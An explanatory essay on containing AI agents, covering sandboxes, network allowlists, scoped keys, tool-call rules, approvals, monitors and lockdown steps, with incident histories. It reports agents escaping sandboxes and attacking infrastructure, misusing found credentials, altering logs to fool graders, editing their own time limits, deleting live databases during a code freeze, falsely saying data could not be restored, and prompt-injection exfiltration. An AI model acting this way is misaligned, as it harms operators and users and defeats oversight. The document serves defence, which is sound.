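A container and a virtual machine probably don't fail independently. An agent that can find a flaw in one is more likely to find a flaw in the other, and an operator who neglects updates is likely to neglect both. Suppose each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing during some test. If the failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 10,000. If they tended to occur together, the chance of both failing would be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and nobody could say where in that range without evidence about that agent and set-up. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026) introduces an open-source benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

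### gVisor, microVMs and separate computers

Several designs fall between an ordinary container and a full virtual machine. One is gVisor, an open-source user-space kernel from Google, which does much of a kernel's work but runs as an ordinary program on top of the real one. When the agent's code makes a system call, gVisor handles it and passes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers to run the code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service, where it must protect its infrastructure and keep customers apart.

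The extra step takes time, and software that needs an unusual kernel feature may not run, although compatibility is improving, according to the project's own site. In a demonstration there, gVisor (2026) put three agents, their models and the chat server they used into separate sandboxes. The developers admit that the arrangement makes no practical sense, but it shows that an operator can give each agent its own sandbox even when the agents have to work together.

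A microVM is a virtual machine with nearly everything optional removed. The best-known one is Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services. It simulates little more than a network card, a disk and a serial port, so it starts quickly and an attacker has fewer devices to probe.

*Sandboxes and Execution Controls*, an anonymous online course module, puts gVisor's slowdown at about 10 to 30 per cent on work that makes many system calls, and Firecracker's start-up at about 125 milliseconds with 5 megabytes of memory. The other entries in this table are typical orders of magnitude rather than measurements.

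| | What separates the agent from the host | Start-up | Extra cost | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Restrictions inside the shared kernel | Under a second | Very little | A kernel flaw exposes the host |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as a program | About a second or less | 10–30% slower on work with many system calls | Some software won't run |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Its own kernel and a few simulated devices | About 125 milliseconds | 5 megabytes each, plus memory for the guest's own software | The host must support virtualisation |
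| Full virtual machine | Its own kernel and many simulated devices | Seconds to a minute | Often gigabytes of memory and disk | Heavier to run and maintain |
| Separate computer | Separate hardware | Minutes | A whole machine | Slow to wipe and hard to multiply |

These start-up times hardly matter for a single experiment. A delay of 125 milliseconds adds about 0.02 per cent to a ten-minute run. The delay becomes important for a laboratory that starts thousands of sandboxes at once, or for a product whose users expect an immediate response. Most other operators spend more time setting up the sandbox than waiting for it to start. *Sandboxing and AI*, a security engineer's survey of the available products, calls the field "exhaustive and exhausting" (akingscote, 2026).

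Convenience can also depend on where the operator already works. Willison asked an agent in a cloud service to test a new microVM product. The agent found that it was already running inside a Firecracker microVM that did not allow nested virtual machines, so it had to move the tests to a different service.

Anthropic ran into other problems with full virtual machines. In the first version of Cowork, the harness ran inside the virtual machine with everything else, so if the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Corporate customers also complained that their security software could no longer monitor the agent, because the virtual machine's isolation blocked it. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

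The company has since moved the harness out of the virtual machine and left only the agent's code inside. AISI's toolkit and the sandboxes Willison has released work the same way. This stops code the agent writes from tampering directly with the program that issues its commands. But the harness still takes in whatever the sandbox returns, and AISI is preparing for agents that might attack it by that route. Anthropic points to a further weakness in Claude Code, where the harness can run a command outside the sandbox. A misleading instruction or a tired user's approval could lead it to do so. A harness that can't make exceptions avoids this problem, whether it runs inside or outside the sandbox.

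Running an agent on a separate physical computer removes the shared kernel and hypervisor. For the personal agent OpenClaw, Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* recommends a dedicated cloud virtual machine or a separate computer, or at least a separate user account. It also advises owners to assume that an attacker will compromise the agent. One person can easily arrange a spare laptop, but if it is connected to the office network, it may be able to reach every printer and file server in the building.

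How strong the barrier should be depends on the test. AISI's toolkit offers Docker containers for getting started, a system for running many containers in more complex tests, and full virtual machines for high-risk ones. The anonymous course module is stricter and treats plain Docker as a defect wherever an attacker might influence the code. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* only recommends a separate kernel, but it requires limits on outgoing traffic and blocks on writing outside the workspace and changing configuration files anywhere. These priorities make sense for coding agents, because NVIDIA is mostly worried about prompt injection, and an attacker who can email the files out doesn't need a kernel flaw. They would be wrong for a test in which the operator has told the agent to look for such flaws.

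### One destructive command in four set-ups

Suppose the programmer's agent tries to clear out temporary files but picks the wrong folder and runs a command that deletes every file it has permission to delete. Cortex's *Sandboxing AI agents*, a post on a software company's engineering blog, ranks this kind of accident as mild compared with the theft of an employee's credentials. It is still a useful test of a sandbox because it involves no cleverness by the agent.

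If the agent runs directly on her laptop, it has her account's permissions. She loses her documents, photographs, saved keys and the project itself. If her files synchronise with a cloud drive, the software may delete the copies there as well, and a backup disk left plugged in could also be erased. The operating system, which is the easiest part to replace, survives because her account can't delete it.

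She may instead run the agent in a container and mount her home folder, so that it can find her settings and tools. She then loses nearly the same things. In a common Docker set-up on Linux, the container's administrator also has administrator rights over the mounted files, so the agent could even delete files that her own account can't. The container isolates the agent from the parts of the laptop she could most easily do without. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison quotes, advises people not to expose home folders, login keys or cloud credentials to an agent.

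If only the project folder is mounted, the photographs and keys are safe. She loses the project and its local version history, because Git, the usual version-control program, stores that history in a hidden folder inside the project. She can fetch everything she has already sent to the shared repository, so she permanently loses only the work since then, perhaps an afternoon's worth.

In a disposable virtual machine that holds a copy of the project, the command destroys only the copy and the agent's work so far. She then has to delete the machine and start a new one rather than reuse it. The outline of AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* includes the heading "Reuse is not reset", and NVIDIA similarly recommends clearing out sandboxes so that code and secrets don't accumulate.

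| | Lost if the agent deletes everything it can | Exposed if the agent sends out everything it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Her own laptop | Personal files, keys, the project | Personal files, keys, the project |
| Container with the home folder mounted | Personal files, keys, the project | Personal files, keys, the project |
| Container with only the project folder | The project since its last outside copy | The project |
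| Disposable virtual machine with a copy | The agent's work so far | The project |

The separate kernel made no difference to this accident. A container with a copy of the project would have protected her just as well, and a virtual machine with the real project folder mounted would have lost the same work as the container did. A separate kernel matters when an agent or an attacker tries to escape. To limit the damage from ordinary mistakes, she should focus on what to mount.

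The right-hand column assumes an open internet connection. Even the disposable virtual machine exposes the whole project, because a thief needs only a copy of the code.

### The network as a separate boundary

Fail-safe defaults are easy to apply to the network at first, because a container's network namespace or a virtual machine's settings can deny all connections. The operator then puts the destinations the agent needs on an allowlist, and a proxy, a server between the sandbox and the outside, refuses requests to any others. The operator can also add a package mirror like the shop's. Thoughtworks calls restricting outgoing traffic the most underrated control for agent safety.

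If a sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, it must block every other way out. Many programs will use a proxy if a setting tells them to, but a program that ignores the setting connects directly. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a scale that grades each layer of a sandbox from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (structural enforcement). Limits that a program can ignore, such as a proxy setting, get a 1, and limits that the kernel enforces and the program can't reverse get a 3.

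An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why containment matters even if the model is well trained. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so the model had no obvious reason to treat them as suspicious. Anthropic concludes that only limits on outgoing traffic and on which folders Claude could read would have prevented this.

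An allowlist can fail even when every address on it is legitimate. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so they were on its allowlist. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy had checked the destination address but not which account would receive the data. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. The proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Anthropic also recommends treating each allowlist entry as permission to use everything that address offers. For example, allowing a code-sharing site for downloads may also let the agent publish there.

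A shared service is harder to isolate. A mirror that fetches new packages on request must be accessible from inside the sandbox and have its own internet connection, so anyone who gains control of it can reach everything it can. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in 2026 through this kind of package service. If the service also stores what the agents send it, agents in separate sandboxes can use it to exchange messages without breaking out of their sandboxes.

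The operator can reduce both dangers by filling the mirror before the run, disconnecting it from the internet and giving the agents read-only access. If a package is missing, the task fails until somebody adds it. This is a small nuisance for the online shop, but in a research programme with thousands of different tasks, staff would face constant requests for missing packages. That is probably why operators prefer a mirror that fetches them automatically.

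An agent can learn a lot about where it is running through even a narrow connection. When AISI asked an OpenClaw agent to explore a sandbox connected only to internal proxies, the agent identified the institute, the full name of its operator and part of the institute's cloud infrastructure. An operator who tells an agent that it is in a simulation, or who hopes it won't recognise a test, should not assume that the sandbox will hide the truth.

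### Harm that stays inside the boundary

Isolation can't prevent an agent from misusing access that its operator gave it on purpose. The Australian assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list did so through a booking system its user wanted it to reach. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, uses this case to distinguish sandboxing, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, from limits on its authority, which control what it may do there. The gym assistant's access was restricted by which part of the booking system it could call, but not by whose reservation it was changing.

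A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the same assistant would have sent the same request to the gym from a microVM or from its own computer in a locked room. Thoughtworks says more generally that a sandbox only separates what people are happy for an agent to access from what they are happy for it to lose. An assistant's useful work often happens outside the sandbox, in other people's inboxes and calendars.

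### The dispute over whether sandboxing is enough

After the summer's incidents, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green addressed this question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), though he says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. One danger he raises is a worm, a harmful message that spreads from agent to agent. In a passage quoted by Willison, Green points out that OpenAI's separately sandboxed agents left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. A worm could spread the same way among people's personal assistants through email, Slack or WhatsApp. Green adds that OpenAI's researchers have evidence that models will pass on such self-copying instructions, though he knows of no case outside a laboratory.

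This is a serious objection to relying on a separate sandbox for each agent. An operator can cut a test agent off from its neighbours, but an assistant that can't read or send messages is not much use. Although sandboxes would still limit what each infected agent could damage, they would not stop the message from spreading through connections that users had deliberately allowed.

Many security practitioners blame badly built sandboxes. In July, before OpenAI published its technical report, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued that even a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have made this sort of escape. He thought the incident surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew this could happen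 and did not take the basic measures to prevent it. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, had expected poorly configured sandboxes among ordinary users and was surprised to find them at leading laboratories. The chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, claims in TechRadar that the incident "would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox." He has a commercial interest in this view, but Anthropic's experience gives it some support. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and the system-call filters in its products have been dependable, while the proxy it wrote itself failed.

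Others doubt that standard components will remain good enough. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Trail of Bits, who conclude that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. They blame the number of features an agent can attack, and a microVM has far fewer, so the finding doesn't rule out every virtual machine. But it is evidence against the idea that operators only need to apply what they already know. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, says in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that his group published designs last year for new software and hardware to make escapes harder, when some people still dismissed the threat as science fiction.

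AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes a position between AI safety researchers and security practitioners. The researchers see the incidents mainly as failures of alignment and expect them to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. The practitioners see companies that neglected basic precautions. The essay agrees with the practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But it argues that the problem isn't solved, because more capable agents will need better controls than anyone has yet built.

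This seems right, and it resolves much of the disagreement, because one camp is mostly talking about last summer and the other about the next few years. They still differ over whether agents will get better at finding flaws faster than defenders can remove them. Agents can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. But defenders have to repair every sandbox in use, because an agent could escape through any one they forget to update.

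## How do narrow permissions, approvals and shutdown limit the damage?

The online shop's agent did its first job on a disposable copy of the code, but some jobs need live data. Suppose the programmer now wants an agent to find customers who have registered twice, so that the shop can merge their accounts. The agent needs access to the database, which holds the records of 40,000 customers. The sandbox still protects her laptop, but the danger to the database depends on what the key she gives the agent allows it to do.

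### One database task under two keys

The easiest key for her to give the agent is her own administrator key. With it, the agent could read every table, change prices, delete the database and create more accounts that would remain after the job ended. Agents with this kind of access have deleted companies' production databases.

The agent only needs to compare names, email addresses and postal addresses, and list the accounts that look like duplicates. The programmer can create a database account for this agent alone, with permission only to read those three columns and write to one new table of suggestions. She then reviews the suggestions and merges the accounts herself. The agent's key expires after two hours.

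| | Administrator key | Scoped key |
|---|---|---|
| Worst deletion | The whole database, and any backups the key covers | The agent's own suggestions |
| Worst false change | Any price, order or account | A wrong suggestion that she accepts |
| Worst disclosure | Everything the shop knows about 40,000 customers | Names, emails and addresses of 40,000 customers |
| After the job | Works until someone revokes it | Expires within two hours |

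The scoped key removes nearly all the danger of deletion, but a leak would still be serious. To limit the harm, the database could show the agent a meaningless code in place of each email address, using the same code for identical addresses. The agent could then find accounts that share an address without seeing the address itself. It would miss a duplicate if the customer had misspelled her email in one account, but a few missed duplicates would probably hurt the shop less than a leak.

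### A separate, short-lived identity for each agent

Giving each agent its own account takes a few minutes, but operators often skip it. According to OpenAI's technical report, many workloads in its research environment shared one credential for the package service, and the company stopped giving it to new workloads only after agents had compromised the service. When agents share a credential, staff may not be able to tell from the log which one did something. Revoking the credential also stops all of them, which gives staff a reason to hesitate.

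In Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a token with narrower rights for that session only. Revoking this token does not lock out the user. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should generally have its own identity or act as an extension of its user and inherit the user's permissions. It suspects the answer is a blend. For an experimental agent, a separate identity seems clearly better, because inherited permissions reflect trust in the user rather than in the agent.

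An agent also has to know whose orders to follow, and narrow permissions limit what an impostor can gain by fooling it. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which twenty researchers worked with and against agents that had access to email, files and a command line in a live laboratory. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to impersonation.

Expiry dates on keys give only limited protection during a run. In July, OpenAI's agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a capable agent could do a lot in two hours. Expiry mostly protects against misuse of forgotten keys, such as the programmer's two-year-old cloud token. It does nothing if the agent can renew the key itself.

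### Limits on writing, speed and spending

Read-only access is a good default because most tasks involve much more reading than writing. Anthropic observes that an operator can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to a live system. A read-only agent can still disclose whatever it reads, so the programmer also hid the email addresses.

When an agent has to change data, it should try the changes on a test system first. The test system needs a separate key that can't open the live one, so that a wrong address in a settings file produces an error message instead of applying the agent's changes to real customers' data.

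Suppose the suggestions turn out well and the programmer lets the agent merge accounts itself. If it can change at most *r* records a minute and someone stops it after *t* minutes, it can damage at most *r* × *t* records. At ten records a minute for half an hour, that is 300 out of 40,000. The limit has to count records rather than requests, because a single database command can change every row in a table. The programmer would have to replace the agent's direct access with a small tool that merges one pair of accounts at a time and counts the records it changes.

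Spending needs a similar cap, because an agent with a cloud account can rent servers as easily as it edits files. Uncontrolled use of computing resources was among the failures Shapira recorded. The programmer needs a limit at which the provider refuses further purchases, since she may be asleep when an email arrives to say the agent has overspent.

Backups let the shop recover from damage these controls don't prevent, provided the agent can't delete or overwrite them. They should be in a separate account whose credentials never enter the agent's environment, and the storage should block deletions for a fixed period. That period has to be longer than the shop takes to notice a problem. If the shop keeps backups for 14 days and discovers after a month that the agent merged the wrong customer records, every remaining copy contains the error.

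### Rules that check each tool call

Database permissions can restrict an agent to certain tables and columns, but they're a clumsy way to express a rule such as "refund a customer only for an order that she returned". The harness can apply such rules because every tool call reaches it as text that names the tool and the values the agent wants to use. Before running a call, the harness passes it to a small, ordinary program that checks it against the rules and then permits it, refuses it or asks a person.

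For a refund tool, the rules might require that the order belongs to the customer asking, that the refund is no more than £50 and that the day's total stays under £500. The program doesn't read the customer's emails or the agent's reasons, so neither can change its decision. A rule that an assistant may change only its own user's bookings would have stopped the Australian assistant from removing another person from a gym's waiting list.

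Rules of this kind suit narrow tools much better than a command line. Someone also has to write them, and Progent, a research system from 2025, provides a small language for doing so. Each rule specifies a tool, the values its inputs may take, and what happens when the agent asks for something else. To save labour, Progent can have a language model draft the rules from the user's request and revise them during the task. It still checks the agent's requests against the rules mechanically, but the quality of the rules then depends on a model again, and an attacker who can influence the drafting might get a looser rule.

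A rule that checks only a request can't detect where the values in it came from. CaMeL, another 2025 system, by researchers at Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, tracks their origins. Suppose the programmer asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from the shop's packaging supplier. One model receives only her request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and can return only those two values. CaMeL then runs the program and labels each value with its origin.

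A fraudster who hides instructions in the invoice can't add a step, because the model that planned the steps never reads the invoice. The fraudster could still supply a false account number. But the number carries a label showing that it came from an email, so a rule can block payment unless the number also appears in the shop's list of suppliers.

Both systems' developers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking and travel while some of the data contains an attacker's instructions. Progent's developers reported far fewer successful attacks and little loss of usefulness. CaMeL completed somewhat fewer tasks than an undefended agent, partly because it has to plan a task before reading the data, which is impossible for a request like "do everything on the list Anna sent me". CaMeL also protects actions better than answers, so a hidden instruction could still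 make a summary of the invoice false.

Some later evidence supports putting the checks in ordinary code. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, mentions research in which every defence that relied on a model eventually failed under sustained attack, while fixed rules in separate application code let nothing through. This is weak evidence for either Progent or CaMeL, because Cross does not identify the research and the rules filtered the system's output rather than its tool calls.

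### Approval by a person

When no rule covers an action, many products ask the user. Claude Code originally asked before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93 per cent of these requests, and its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives a figure of 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attentive reviewer would have approved those too. The important figure is the share of dangerous requests that people refuse, which an approval rate doesn't measure. But Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

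Suppose a programmer gets 50 approval prompts a day and one in 500 is dangerous. She sees a dangerous one about every ten working days. In between, she correctly approves about 499 requests, and reading each one carefully takes a little time and reveals no problem. The dangerous request appears in the same box, with the same button, as all the others.

Sandboxing makes most approval prompts unnecessary. The 84 per cent reduction that Anthropic measured would leave this programmer with eight prompts a day. If the eliminated prompts were mostly for harmless commands inside the workspace, the remaining eight are also more likely to need her attention.

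Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. They have moved from checking each step to watching the whole task. This may be a better use of a skilled person's time, and it can catch an agent that spends an hour on the wrong problem, though not a deletion that takes a second. Anthropic adds that this kind of oversight requires users who can notice the agent drifting off course, and that it works less well for people running several agents at once.

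In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model checks each command before it runs. By the company's figures, it blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and misses about 17 per cent of overeager ones. Anthropic has made auto mode the default on several of its plans and says that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. The company is judging its own product, and it also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes. Still, the comparison is plausible, because tired people review commands poorly. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and no substitute for it.

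Approval works best when it is rare and the person can judge what the agent is asking. Almost anyone will stop at "Delete 38,000 customer records from the live shop?", but the database command that does it may look routine even to a programmer. Cowork's users are mostly office workers who can't be expected to read commands, so Anthropic chose a different design that relies on a fixed boundary.

### Whether written instructions are a safeguard

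An operator can also simply tell the agent what it must not do. Anthropic's Siren study, published on 24 November 2026, shows how much this helps. The researchers gave Claude models routine maintenance tasks in 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful outside each one, such as a file or a credential. Some tasks were impossible to finish without leaving the sandbox, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). The prompts added urgency or asked for a thorough search, but none gave permission to leave.

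ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports Anthropic's announcement that recent models looked, reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox 21 to 32 per cent of the time across more than 1,700 scenarios. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2 per cent or less.

It is less serious for an agent to look outside than to misuse what it finds there. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that, without the added rules, in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of scenarios the four newest models used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The figure was 12.7 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. Typically, the agent used a credential it had found because it had convinced itself that the task permitted this. Anthropic had already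 seen the same overreach in its own offices.

Six rules told the agent, among other things, not to use credentials unrelated to its task, and to stop and tell someone if it lacked access it needed. A tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox also helped, by itself lowering the rate of leaving the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. An agent presumably does better when it has an acceptable way to end an impossible task.

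These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, as Infobae notes. Everyday rates may be lower, because Anthropic built the scenarios to tempt the models and ran them without the safeguards of its products. But the four newest models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 per cent for the two older ones. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they suspected a test. If suspicion was the reason, they could behave worse when they believe a situation is real.

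OpenAI ran a similar comparison after the Hugging Face incident. It built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assignment during ExploitGym tasks. It ran the test once with the light, generic instructions it uses for research models and once with the harness and instructions of a released product. In preliminary experiments, the product setup can reduce the rate to less than 1 per cent of the baseline.

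That is a very large effect, but it's hard to know what it means in practice because OpenAI does not give the baseline. If the model originally attacked outside systems in one run out of ten, the new rate would be below one in 1,000. Across 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed, that could still mean up to about 140 attacks. The harness and the instructions changed together, so nobody can say how much the instructions contributed. OpenAI also describes the product harness as ChatGPT's in one part of its report and Codex's in another.

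### Why a lower rate is not a boundary

Even a low failure rate makes at least one failure likely over enough runs. If an agent ignores its instructions in 2 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. An attacker can also repeat attempts deliberately. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them.

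The rate also depends on the model. With the same six rules in its instructions, Mythos 5 still left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios, while the newest models did so in about 2 per cent or less. Switching models can therefore change how well the rules work, even if their wording stays the same.

With the programmer's scoped key, by contrast, the database rejects the hundredth attempt to delete a customer just as it did the first, whichever model is used and however good the agent's reasons sound. The restriction could still have a flaw that lets an agent through, but people can find and repair a flaw, and the repair then holds for every run. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents likewise warns that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and that an agent may try another route after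 it meets a block.

Operators should write the instructions anyway. An agent that tests the boundary in 2 per cent of runs rather than 30 has fewer chances to exploit a hidden flaw. It also sets off fewer alarms, so staff are more likely to take each one seriously. Kaviani, one of Siren's two authors, told Wired that models will keep getting better at finding unknown flaws, and that the question will become whether they refrain from using them. If she is right, good behaviour will matter most when a boundary fails.

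A monitor outside the model falls between an instruction and a boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Cross reports that in replays of Siren's misuse cases, Claude Code's monitor blocked the first offending command 96 to 100 per cent of the time. These figures probably overstate how well the monitor works, because Anthropic had also used Siren to calibrate it. Such a classifier can still miss suspicious actions, but unlike the agent it has no task to finish, and its alarm can start a lockdown.

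### A lockdown in order

Suppose an alert shows that the programmer's agent is using a credential she never gave it. She should stop the run before revoking the credential, because an agent that is still running might look for another, as agents in Anthropic's incident log did when they lacked authorisation. She should also stop other runs with the same task or model and make sure no scheduler restarts them.

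Shutting down a model completely is difficult at a large company. On 20 July OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym runs and then blocked new ones. Staff reported that all workloads of the responsible model family were shut down by 23 July, but they then found another version of the model still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

Next she revokes credentials, including any that the agent found or made. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. The day before, agents using a different internal model had regained administrator access with key material left behind by earlier runs. If a service uses a master key to issue credentials and an agent may have seen it, revoking individual credentials is useless until someone replaces that key.

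Then she cuts the network, which isolates any program the agent left running. OpenAI at first denied its research workloads all outgoing connections and blocked their access to the package service. If data is visibly leaving and one switch would stop it, she should cut the network first. Otherwise she can wait a few minutes, because cutting the network may also disconnect the responders and the system that collects the logs.

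The logs and the agent's files need to be preserved before anyone wipes or rebuilds a machine. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used. Without those files, the company might have taken longer to connect its alert with the break-in Hugging Face had announced four days earlier. The logs should also be stored where the agent can't write to them. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to fool the automated graders, although no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors relied on.

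Finally, she tells the people affected, because they can do things she can't, such as replacing their own passwords or removing a program the agent started on their computers. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were looking at the same incident. If an operator waits until she is certain before calling, she may be waiting for evidence that only the other side has. A second person, if there is one, can start the calls while she is still cutting connections.

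### What has to exist beforehand

Staff can stop all of a model's runs only if they already have a list of what is running and a tool that can halt the runs together. OpenAI was still developing a company-wide tool of this kind when it published its report in August. The tool would let staff halt tests by workload, agent or type of task.

The alert has to reach someone who is allowed to act on it. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert in late June and advised that the run did not need to stop. Under the company's new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This changes the response to doubtful cases, which are the most common. OpenAI is also working on a system that automatically ends a test if nobody answers the page. It is also working to settle in advance who may pause a run, isolate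 a system or approve a restart.

Restarting requires as much care as stopping. OpenAI had already carried out a smaller lockdown on 5 July. It took the compromised package service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the service with tighter limits and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet the next day. Since the second lockdown, OpenAI has decided separately whether to restart each workload, and it does not automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber tests.

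The online shop needs much less. The programmer needs one command that ends the job, a page where she can disable the agent's database account, a copy of the logs on another machine and the phone numbers of the hosting company and the payment provider. When she tests the stop control, she should rehearse the other steps too. If the agent merges ten accounts a minute, fully stopping it within five minutes of the alert instead of 30 reduces the worst case from 300 damaged records to 50.

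## Why have developers and companies run agents without containment?

Most of the precautions a small operator needs take an hour or two to set up, and the principles behind them are fifty years old. Yet between 2024 and 2026, several technically skilled people gave agents far more access than the task required, then explained publicly how it had happened. Their accounts are the best evidence of what they were thinking, but they wrote them after something had gone wrong and had reasons to present themselves as careful, or at least as good-humored about it.

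### A desktop computer that would not start

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. In the autumn of 2024 he wanted to connect to his desktop computer from his laptop but didn't know the desktop's address on his network, so he asked an agent to find it. The agent was a simple wrapper that let Claude run commands on the laptop and read the output.

The agent had more access than this errand suggests. The laptop held keys for SSH, the usual program for controlling one computer from another, so the agent could log in to the desktop without a password. Red Sky Alliance's *Don't Pipe an LLM Raw into /bin/bash* adds that Shlegeris's account on the desktop had administrator rights, which gave the agent full control of the machine.

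The agent's user walked away and forgot about it. According to his post, quoted in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes admin mode*, he came back ten minutes later to find that the agent had logged in to the desktop, upgraded much of its software, including the kernel, and edited the settings that control how the computer starts. By then he was "amused enough to just let it continue", and afterwards the computer would no longer start.

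An account without administrator rights would have let the agent find the desktop and log in, but not upgrade it. Shlegeris says he had not expected the agent to use administrator rights. In a comment that Red Sky Alliance quotes, he says he thought it would find the computer and then stop. That explains the first ten minutes, before he saw what the agent was doing. He then let it continue because he was curious, and the computer he put at risk was his own.

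### A research agent that edited its own time limit

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners presented The AI Scientist, an agent that thought of ideas for machine learning research, wrote and ran code to test them, and wrote a paper about the results. It could edit the experiment files and run them on the researchers' computers, and the researchers said there was very little sandboxing.

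In one run, the agent wrote code that restarted its own script, so copies of the program multiplied until a person stepped in. In another, it saved its progress at every step of an experiment and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments hit the researchers' time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It also sometimes imported software libraries the researchers did not know.

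The losses were small, mainly storage, computing time and someone's attention. But the agent could edit the file that set the time limit, so the limit was not containment in the strict sense. If the host computer had enforced a limit from outside, the experiment would have ended whatever the file contained, and a container's process limit would have stopped the copies from multiplying.

The researchers recommended that anyone who runs the system sandbox it strictly, in a container with a cap on storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic papers. They had not done this themselves, and the closest they came to giving a reason was to say that the lack of guardrails had advantages. For example, when they forgot to create a folder for the results, the agent noticed the error and fixed it. This is a weak argument for leaving out the sandbox, because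 the agent could have created the folder inside a container too.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent part of July 2025 building an application with the agent of Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing it. He documented the experiment publicly each day. The agent wrote the code, ran the application and had direct access to its database. At that time, the development and live versions of the application shared the same database.

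On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live data, including records of more than 1,200 business executives. He had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes without his permission. The agent told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded, but he lost some days of work and no longer trusted the product.

The agent should have worked on a separate development database, and the freeze should have been a setting that removed its permission to write. Lemkin had only typed the freeze into the conversation as an instruction. He explained that he had repeated it many times and concluded that the product gave him no way to enforce it.

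Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and did not blame the customer. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its restoration tools and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent but it cannot change anything. Lemkin could not have separated the databases himself without leaving Replit, so a warning to users would have achieved much less than the new default.

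### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's live database. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while his customers were still without their records.

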